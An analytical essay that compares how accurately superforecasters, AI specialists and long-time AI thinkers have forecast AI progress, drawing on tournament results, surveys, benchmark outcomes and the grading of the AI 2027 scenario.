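Shared sources can make people expect TAI too late as well as too early. Anyone who relied on Bio Anchors also adopted its low estimate of algorithmic progress. Deferring to it may have countered the selection effect by giving people inclined to expect TAI early a reason to choose later dates.

Some forecasters try to limit the problem. On the forum page for Forethought's essay on broad timelines, one says they usually give probabilities close to those they would give without deferring to anyone, so that people don't end up copying opinions that were themselves copied. The forecaster admits this is hard, because talking to many people has shaped their views.

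People also have reasons to prefer some answers over others. The superforecaster who defended the XPT results argued that if people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which is a hard belief to give up. A superforecaster who raised her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. But social pressure probably affects both sides. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to the opinions of people you respect may be sensible, but it also means that members of a group are likely to be wrong together.

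### What forecasting tournaments select for

Superforecasters are also a selected group, drawn from tournaments mostly about short-term politics. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence of their skill at forecasting technical subjects, the distant future or unprecedented events.

The filter may also favour people who expect little to change. Change was uncommon in the Good Judgment Project questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed, and most groups of forecasters expected too much of it. Someone who habitually bet on things staying the same would have had an advantage even without understanding the countries involved. The top ranks of such a tournament could fill with people who expect slow change, just as the field in the example at the start of this section filled with people who expected early TAI. We would expect this process to favour the sceptics' assumption that the world usually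 changes slowly, though it may also be a good assumption.

Some XPT participants showed little familiarity with the arguments about AI. One team suggested that we might be living in a simulation whose operators would stop us from building AGI. Answers to a survey after the tournament also suggest that neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts had thought very hard about TAI, which the survey defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the chance by the later date can't be lower. The AI experts' medians were more inconsistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

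In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one commenter said that several of the worried experts had forecasting records as good as the sceptics' or better, even on short-term geopolitical questions.

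## How AI specialists and general forecasters have scored on AI questions

Enough short-term questions about AI have now closed to compare specialists' scores with those of good general forecasters. These questions cover topics such as test results and company revenue, not the arrival of TAI. One survey asked people how many years of experience they had in AI, but none of this work appears to have recorded hours of thought about TAI, so labels such as "domain expert" again have to serve as a rough stand-in for thinking time.

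### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

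The two groups were further apart on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions. Three were about the scores language models would reach on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

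| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped, since someone who followed AI research in 2022 had more reason to expect rapid improvement than someone relying on the general rule that the world changes slowly.

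Four questions are very little evidence, though, and their outcomes were closely connected. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts gave this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. But the same improvement in language models raised all three test scores and probably helped with the Olympiad too. If we treat the four outcomes as a single event, the factor is the typical ratio for one question, slightly under three. The right figure is probably much closer to three than to 65, which is a modest reason to prefer AI experts' views on AI progress.

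The climate results are another reason for caution. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

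In both fields, the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which happened to make them more accurate on AI but less accurate in the other field. Optimists may be more likely to enter a field, as AI Impacts suggested of AI. If AI had stalled in 2022, the same optimism would have made the AI experts look worse than the superforecasters, so we can't tell from one field that advanced quickly whether they did better because they knew more or because they were optimistic.

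Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The overall tie between the two groups therefore reflects many questions on which little happened, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in a fast-changing field like AI.

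Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. A reader in 2022 would have gained far more by pooling forecasts than by picking the right kind of forecaster. However, pooling could not have corrected the AI forecasts, because both groups were wrong in the same direction. Forecasters also needed some skill or knowledge. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the 3rd percentile.

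The next large batch of questions closes in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. So far, forecasters' accuracy has had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

### Earlier contests on the same tests

Forecasters had already made this mistake the year before the XPT. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted future scores on MATH and MMLU. They badly underestimated progress, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated it again, even though the first contest's results were public by then.

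*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts underestimated progress even more than these forecasters did, which is the reverse of the XPT result. It also describes AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The researchers expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

The two sets of experts may have differed in how much they had thought about AI's future. Few machine-learning researchers have thought about it a great deal, while the XPT's experts had volunteered to spend months debating catastrophic risks. If that explains the difference in their results, thinking about where AI is heading helps forecasters more than building it does. But this is only a guess, because the people and the questions also differed in other ways.

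### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the organisation AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

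These people had much shorter timelines than the superforecasters in the XPT and were mostly early in their careers. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard maths problems. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 means matching a strong human solution.

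| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

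The benchmark forecasts were good except for a large miss on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies not to publicize high hacking scores because the scores would invite scrutiny. Others did not extrapolate from earlier scores and only remarked that the test looked hard. Recent news also helped the group, since about two-thirds of respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the top SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 72%.

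They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, while public concern barely rose. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8 times.

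The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that AI would invent new threats but underestimated how much it would help beginners. Superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in another study that Epoch AI mentions.

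Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The late group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The early group had tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but results were above the median forecast on some tests and below it on others, so neither group gained much. The comparison includes few serious sceptics, because roughly four-fifths of the late group still expected such machines by 2040.

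Epoch AI also contrasts Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so more shared knowledge does not seem to resolve this kind of disagreement.

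Some people who work on AI forecasting did very well in the survey. Ajeya Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters elsewhere, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 forecasters. All three are staff members at the organisation behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3.

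All five finished in the top tenth. This is less remarkable than if they had been picked in advance, because we have no list of long-time thinkers who took part and did badly. Lifland, a colleague of the three staff members, was in charge of deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method, although he kept his own name off the leaderboard. Several of the five are also practised forecasters, so we can't tell from their ranks whether they did well because of their time spent thinking about AI or their general forecasting skill. Still, this is some of the better evidence that the people most involved in AI know more about its near future than other enthusiasts do.

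### Cotra's own scorecard

Cotra reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast within days. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, far below the $30.5 billion she reports as the result. She somewhat overestimated public concern.

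People usually say that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks and overestimate how useful it will be, but Cotra made the opposite mistakes. She thinks she made the usual ones in previous years but can't be sure, because she didn't write down clear predictions then.

Much of her revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, not from her understanding of AI. She multiplied the survey's figure, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected. If she had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, she would have forecast about $24 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about 60% of her error, so an hour of checking it might have improved her forecast more than another year of thinking about AI.

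One of Cotra's new forecasts in January 2026 was for METR's time horizon on software tasks at the end of that year, this time at 50% success. The best AI then had a horizon of nearly five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she chose 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

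A month later, Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by then. She was working at METR by this time, so few people were closer to the data.

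Cotra's list of things AI probably still couldn't do by the end of 2026 included writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She was about 80% confident of each item. AI has since done far more than that. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Cotra expected about one of her five items to be wrong, so one miss doesn't count against her calibration, but the size of this one is striking.

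Other specialists were similarly surprised in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two models that performed well above its author's expectations, and a third that exceeded his expectations even after he had accounted for the first two. Another team measured how long a task AI could do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months they were testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length for that model at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

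These specialists do not always err in the same direction. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most benchmarks for 2025 and too low on software a few weeks into 2026. Progress comes in jumps whose timing nobody predicts well, and each jump makes a whole group of forecasters wrong at the same time. Spending more hours on a forecast would help with that only if it let forecasters predict when the next jump was coming.

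### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so people can check it long before its most dramatic events are due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures Project, expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means that the world is moving exactly as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%, so a change that the scenario placed ten months ahead would take about fifteen.

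Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario predicted that leading companies would reach that value in June. Computing power grew roughly as predicted.

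The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are counted. The authors averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. The authors preferred the lower figures because they considered computing power less informative about how capable AI is becoming. Time horizons were even harder to grade, because they had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model but only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

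Later in 2026 the authors raised their estimate of progress to roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The estimate may have risen partly because they dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. They named public concern about AI as their biggest miss and saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, a merger the scenario had placed in mid-2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI good enough to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

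Outsiders have made similar checks. *Checking in on AI-2027* examined a prediction about computer use that was due in August 2025, and found that a model came within three percentage points of it in late September. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, and in April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Its author, who works on AI adoption in companies, says most predictions about AI's abilities are running late, while those about security and politics are arriving early. Yet the scorecard lists only four predictions as "behind", though the 13 it lists as "emerging" could include many that are also late.

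*AI 2027* was not its authors' central forecast, which matters when we use these grades to judge them. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario came out, a year later than the events it describes, so he roughly expected the world to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario.

Kokotajlo also has an older forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI that he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, with exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge, and the forecast can't be given a Brier score because it didn't include probabilities.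 But Kokotajlo wrote it in the same year that Steinhardt's forecasters were badly underestimating AI, and both of the dates he got wrong were too late.

### A slower forecast of superhuman coders

The closest thing to a direct comparison between long-time AI thinkers and general forecasters is in *AI 2027*. Its timelines forecast included separate estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Five FutureSearch forecasters studied Kokotajlo and Lifland's models and made their own versions. They expected a superhuman coder in 2032, which would take about three times as long as the other forecasters predicted, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025).

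They thought this because they expected research to hit bottlenecks, companies to put selling products ahead of speeding up their own research, and governments to intervene. These reasons had little to do with the technology. FutureSearch called this more of an "outside view", meaning one based on what usually delays big projects. We would expect this sort of argument from people with broad forecasting experience and fewer hours on AI.

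During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast later, to 2029, and Lifland moved his to about 2032. In October, FutureSearch took this as light evidence that it had been right to forecast a later date. In early 2026, METR's time horizons began doubling about every four months, faster than the five and a half months Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. Both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, and *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved FutureSearch's forecast from 2032 to 2031.

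The evidence from October was weak because it consisted of other people's opinions, which tend to shift in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared the published forecasts of well-known forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Forecasters who respond to the same few charts and new models will agree on the direction of each change, whether or not their dates are accurate.

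As of December 2026, neither side's date for a superhuman coder has arrived, so nobody can score the main forecasts, but we can compare the pace of progress so far. If everything took three times as long as in the scenario, progress would be at about 33% of the scenario's pace. The authors estimated the actual pace at 65% and then at 70 to 90%, roughly two to three times that figure. However, the authors are a party to the disagreement, and the obstacles FutureSearch expects might cause most of their delay in the last steps before a superhuman coder.

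The obstacles did appear. In its October review, FutureSearch judged that only Anthropic was heavily focused on using AI to speed up its own research, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products. In February 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, though a judge blocked the designation. By April, FutureSearch still thought the obstacles were real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development much. So far, its forecasters seem to have identified the right obstacles but overestimated their effect.

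### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is running a larger comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. The panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Institute does not appear to have published any accuracy scores from it yet. According to the discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected a mistake in its first report after titotal and others noticed a problem with how it had presented a question about what other panel members would say.

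The 2022 gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts has closed. In April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050.

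The superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts have. The panel rated how much AI will matter by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly where the experts had started, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This suggests that the experts' extra knowledge gave them an early advantage, and that good forecasters can make up much of it once they follow the subject regularly.

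Experts and superforecasters can still both be wrong. The same survey asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, and the error in both groups' medians would be far larger than the difference between them.

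The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for each of these seven mathematics problems. The experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both among the seven, so AI did in 2026 what both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. The question hasn't formally resolved, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution.

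Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had put the chance for 2030 at 40%. Reading the Clay Institute's rules led him to put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. He raised his 2030 figure mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had remarked that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, and he suspects that some other forecasters never saw the remark. If the Clay Institute accepts a solution to one of the problems by 2030, Mayland's forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.36, and the two groups' medians about 0.63.

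## Whether accuracy on short, narrow questions carries over to transformative AI

Nobody has a track record of predicting when TAI will arrive, so a forecaster's record on elections or benchmark scores is useful only if people who do well on those questions also tend to do well on this one. There is some evidence on how far forecasting skill carries over to more distant questions or to other fields.

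### More distant questions and unfamiliar fields

Tetlock's study of political experts included shorter-term and longer-term questions, and questions inside and outside each expert's specialty, so he could check whether the same people did well on both kinds. The table gives the correlations that Atanasov and Himmelstein list from his book. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two experts picked at random, the one who did better on one kind of question also did better on the other, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

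| Kinds of question compared | Skill | Correlation | Chance that the better expert is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term | Calibration | 0.53 | 68% |
| Short-term and long-term | Discrimination | 0.44 | 65% |
| Inside and outside the specialty | Calibration | 0.39 | 63% |
| Inside and outside the specialty | Discrimination | 0.31 | 60% |

If skill didn't carry over at all, the last column would be 50%. So it carries over partly, but less well between fields than between short and long questions. "Long-term" here generally meant a few years, though, because nearly all the questions in the book closed within five years.

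Luck also makes these correlations lower than the underlying correlations between the skills. In the Good Judgment Project, people's errors on two random halves of their questions had a correlation of about 0.75. If Tetlock's scores were equally reliable, the underlying correlation between short-term and long-term calibration would be 0.53 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.71.

A superforecaster who gives a date for TAI is forecasting in a new field and over a much longer horizon, a combination Tetlock's figures don't cover. The change of field alone seems to have made superforecasters less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

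Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Steinhardt's contests on benchmark scores, where the superforecasters were the least accurate. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters still predicted scores that were too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says the experts did worse than the forecasters, so the ranking is uncertain.

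### Metaculus scores by distance

Metaculus has scored its forecasts at several points before questions resolved. It publishes an ordinary community forecast and a weighted one, which gives more influence to people with good records and adjusts the result. The table shows average Brier scores from when the site had 1,710 resolved questions.

| Time before the question resolved | All questions | Weighted | Community | AI questions | Weighted | Community |
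|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.128 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.119 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0 | – | – |

The weighted forecast scored as well three years ahead as one month ahead, but these scores aren't directly comparable because each row covers a different set of questions. Questions that stay open for years more often end in "no", which makes them easier. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.09 on events that each have a 10% chance, compared with 0.25 on events that each have a 50% chance.

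The five-year scores are worse, but they come from only eight questions. If the crowd gave one event a 10% chance and it happened, that question would add 0.81 ÷ 8, or about 0.10, to the average. That is more than half of the weighted forecast's score of 0.182. The three-year figures for AI come from one question, so we can learn almost nothing from them.

The gap between the weighted and community forecasts is more informative. It grew from 0.006 a month ahead to 0.034 a year ahead and was still 0.029 at three years, which suggests that forecasters' track records remain useful up to three years ahead. On AI questions a year ahead, the community did no better than always answering 50%, while the weighted forecast did much better. But there were only 13 of these questions, and some of the improvement may come from the formula's other adjustments rather than from giving better forecasters more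 weight.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help them judge whose long-run forecasts to trust more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that it hasn't done so yet. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger and colleagues also report that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much.

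Forecasting accuracy doesn't support either side, so we can't argue that everyone should relax because the better forecasters are less worried about AI, or that everyone should worry because they are more worried. But accuracy could still help people get the answer right.

Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 10%. Half of the accurate forecasters say 8% and half say 12%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 2% and half say 18%. Both groups average 10%, so accuracy doesn't correlate with how worried people are. Yet the accurate forecasters are off by two percentage points and the others by eight. The Institute looked at whether accurate people gave higher or lower numbers, which would miss a pattern like this.

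A real correlation could also be too weak for the XPT to detect. Few of its questions had resolved, and the participants' scores were close together, so much of their ranking may be luck. The forecasts were also about catastrophes such as human extinction, and someone could be good at predicting when TAI will arrive but bad at judging how dangerous it will be.

Still, the result suggests that short-run track records don't help in choosing between the two sides. If good and bad short-run forecasters hold the same range of views about 2100, their forecasts for 2100 will score the same on average, whatever happens.

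### What a benchmark score means

A record on AI questions is closer to the subject, but two people who disagree completely about TAI can still have similar records. For example, Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil thought it was decades away. Epoch AI points out that someone with Erdil's view need not expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, because he may think that high scores are weak evidence of how close we are to AGI.

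Here is an invented example. Two forecasters each give an 80% chance that AI will beat human experts on every major benchmark by 2030. If that happens, one of them gives a 70% chance of TAI by 2040 and the other gives 10%. If it doesn't, both give 5%. Their overall chances of TAI by 2040 are:

- 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%
- 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 9%

If AI beats the experts by 2030, both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.04 on the benchmark question. If they answered a hundred more benchmark questions identically, they would still be tied, even though one thinks TAI by 2040 is six times as likely as the other does.

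The difference comes entirely from their judgment about what a high score implies. Epoch AI uses RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, to show how hard that judgment is. Its seven tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects running in parallel. A system could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to take over a research team's work.

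Thousands of hours of thought might help most, if they help at all, in judging what AI test scores show about real jobs. Someone who has spent years on the question has had time to work out which parts of a job the tests leave out, and to see what happened after AI passed earlier tests. A newcomer with an afternoon may take the scores at face value or dismiss them all.

This judgment also gets the least feedback, so years of thinking may make an opinion more elaborate without making it more accurate. People could write down what they expect high scores to lead to, but Open Philanthropy notes that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast can take a lot of skill and effort, especially over long periods.

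Parts of the judgment can be tested sooner. If benchmarks greatly exaggerate how useful AI is, revenue should lag behind them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once said that models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks most of its survey results supported him, but that revenue, which far exceeded the forecasts, may be a counterexample. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Revenue can't settle the question, though, because companies could pay a great deal for AI that helps their staff but can't replace them.

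### Why good forecasters may be a poor fit

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) that people who excel at short-term questions are an imperfect fit for long-term ones.

One of his worries is that forecasters learn habits from short-range questions that don't suit long-range ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting the next six months but may be wrong for the next thirty years. Forecasters may not notice they are relying on it, because they often can't say where their intuitions came from. Those who learned to forecast during a period of fairly slow technological change may also have adapted to that pace.

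Sempere also points out that someone who always predicts no change can have a better record than someone who gives the correct probability, until the change happens. He imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. In each year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.0004 and the second scores a perfect 0. The second forecaster has an 82% chance of still having the better record after ten years, because that is the chance that no catastrophe happens in that time.

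Their Brier scores differ very little even after the catastrophe. If it happens once in fifty years, the first forecaster averages 0.0196 and the second, who said it was impossible, averages 0.0200. A forecaster's average over many questions is therefore a poor guide to how seriously she takes unlikely but enormous changes, and TAI may be one of these.

Sempere notes that forecasting sites pay badly or not at all, so forecasting is mostly a hobby, and that Metaculus's scoring system rewarded people for answering many questions. As a result, forecasters learned to spend fairly little time on each one. If forecasting TAI takes deep research, their quick answers may reflect these incentives and understate how well they could do if they were paid to spend a month on the question.

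Sempere cites the blogger Dan Luu's review of well-known futurists' track records. Luu found that those who applied a few big ideas to everything, with only a shallow grasp of each subject, generally did badly. That fits Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, but the more accurate futurists in Luu's review understood their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes.

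But Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to predict the rise of large language models, despite having worked on the dangers of advanced AI for many years. More hours of thinking won't help much if forecasters don't consider the right possibility.

A good argument for the generalists is that the date of TAI also depends on regulation, adoption and the wider economy, where experts on neural networks have no special track record. Good generalists at least have practice forecasting elections, laws and prices, although over months rather than decades.

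Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that luck may matter much less in a question about AGI than in a sports match. Someone who understood economics well enough could work out whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or make them more productive. On this view, knowledge could greatly improve forecasts of TAI. But the forecaster would need to understand both the technology and the economy extremely well, and after ten thousand hours studying one, she might still be a beginner in the other.

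### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project combines years of thought with narrow measurements. The original date in *AI 2027* depended little on a formal model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and mainly needed training on those. The timelines model came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

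In 2026 the team published regular updates, changing its forecast dates in response to new measurements. The first main milestone is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is similar to the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* but slightly less demanding.

The model originally estimated when that would happen from METR's time horizons. The estimate depended on how fast the horizon was doubling and how long it would have to be for an automated coder. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one.

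We can estimate the effect of each change by assuming that the horizon starts at an hour and a half and doubles at a steady rate. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year task takes 6,000 hours, which is about 12 doublings away, or 66 months at the old rate. A one-year task is 10.4 doublings away, or 42 months at the new rate. The faster doubling alone would have shortened the time by 18 months, and the lower requirement alone by about nine. The full model produces earlier dates because it includes AI speeding up its own development.

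Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's data supported the change in doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change is a judgment about what a time horizon means, and it is much harder to check than the doubling time.

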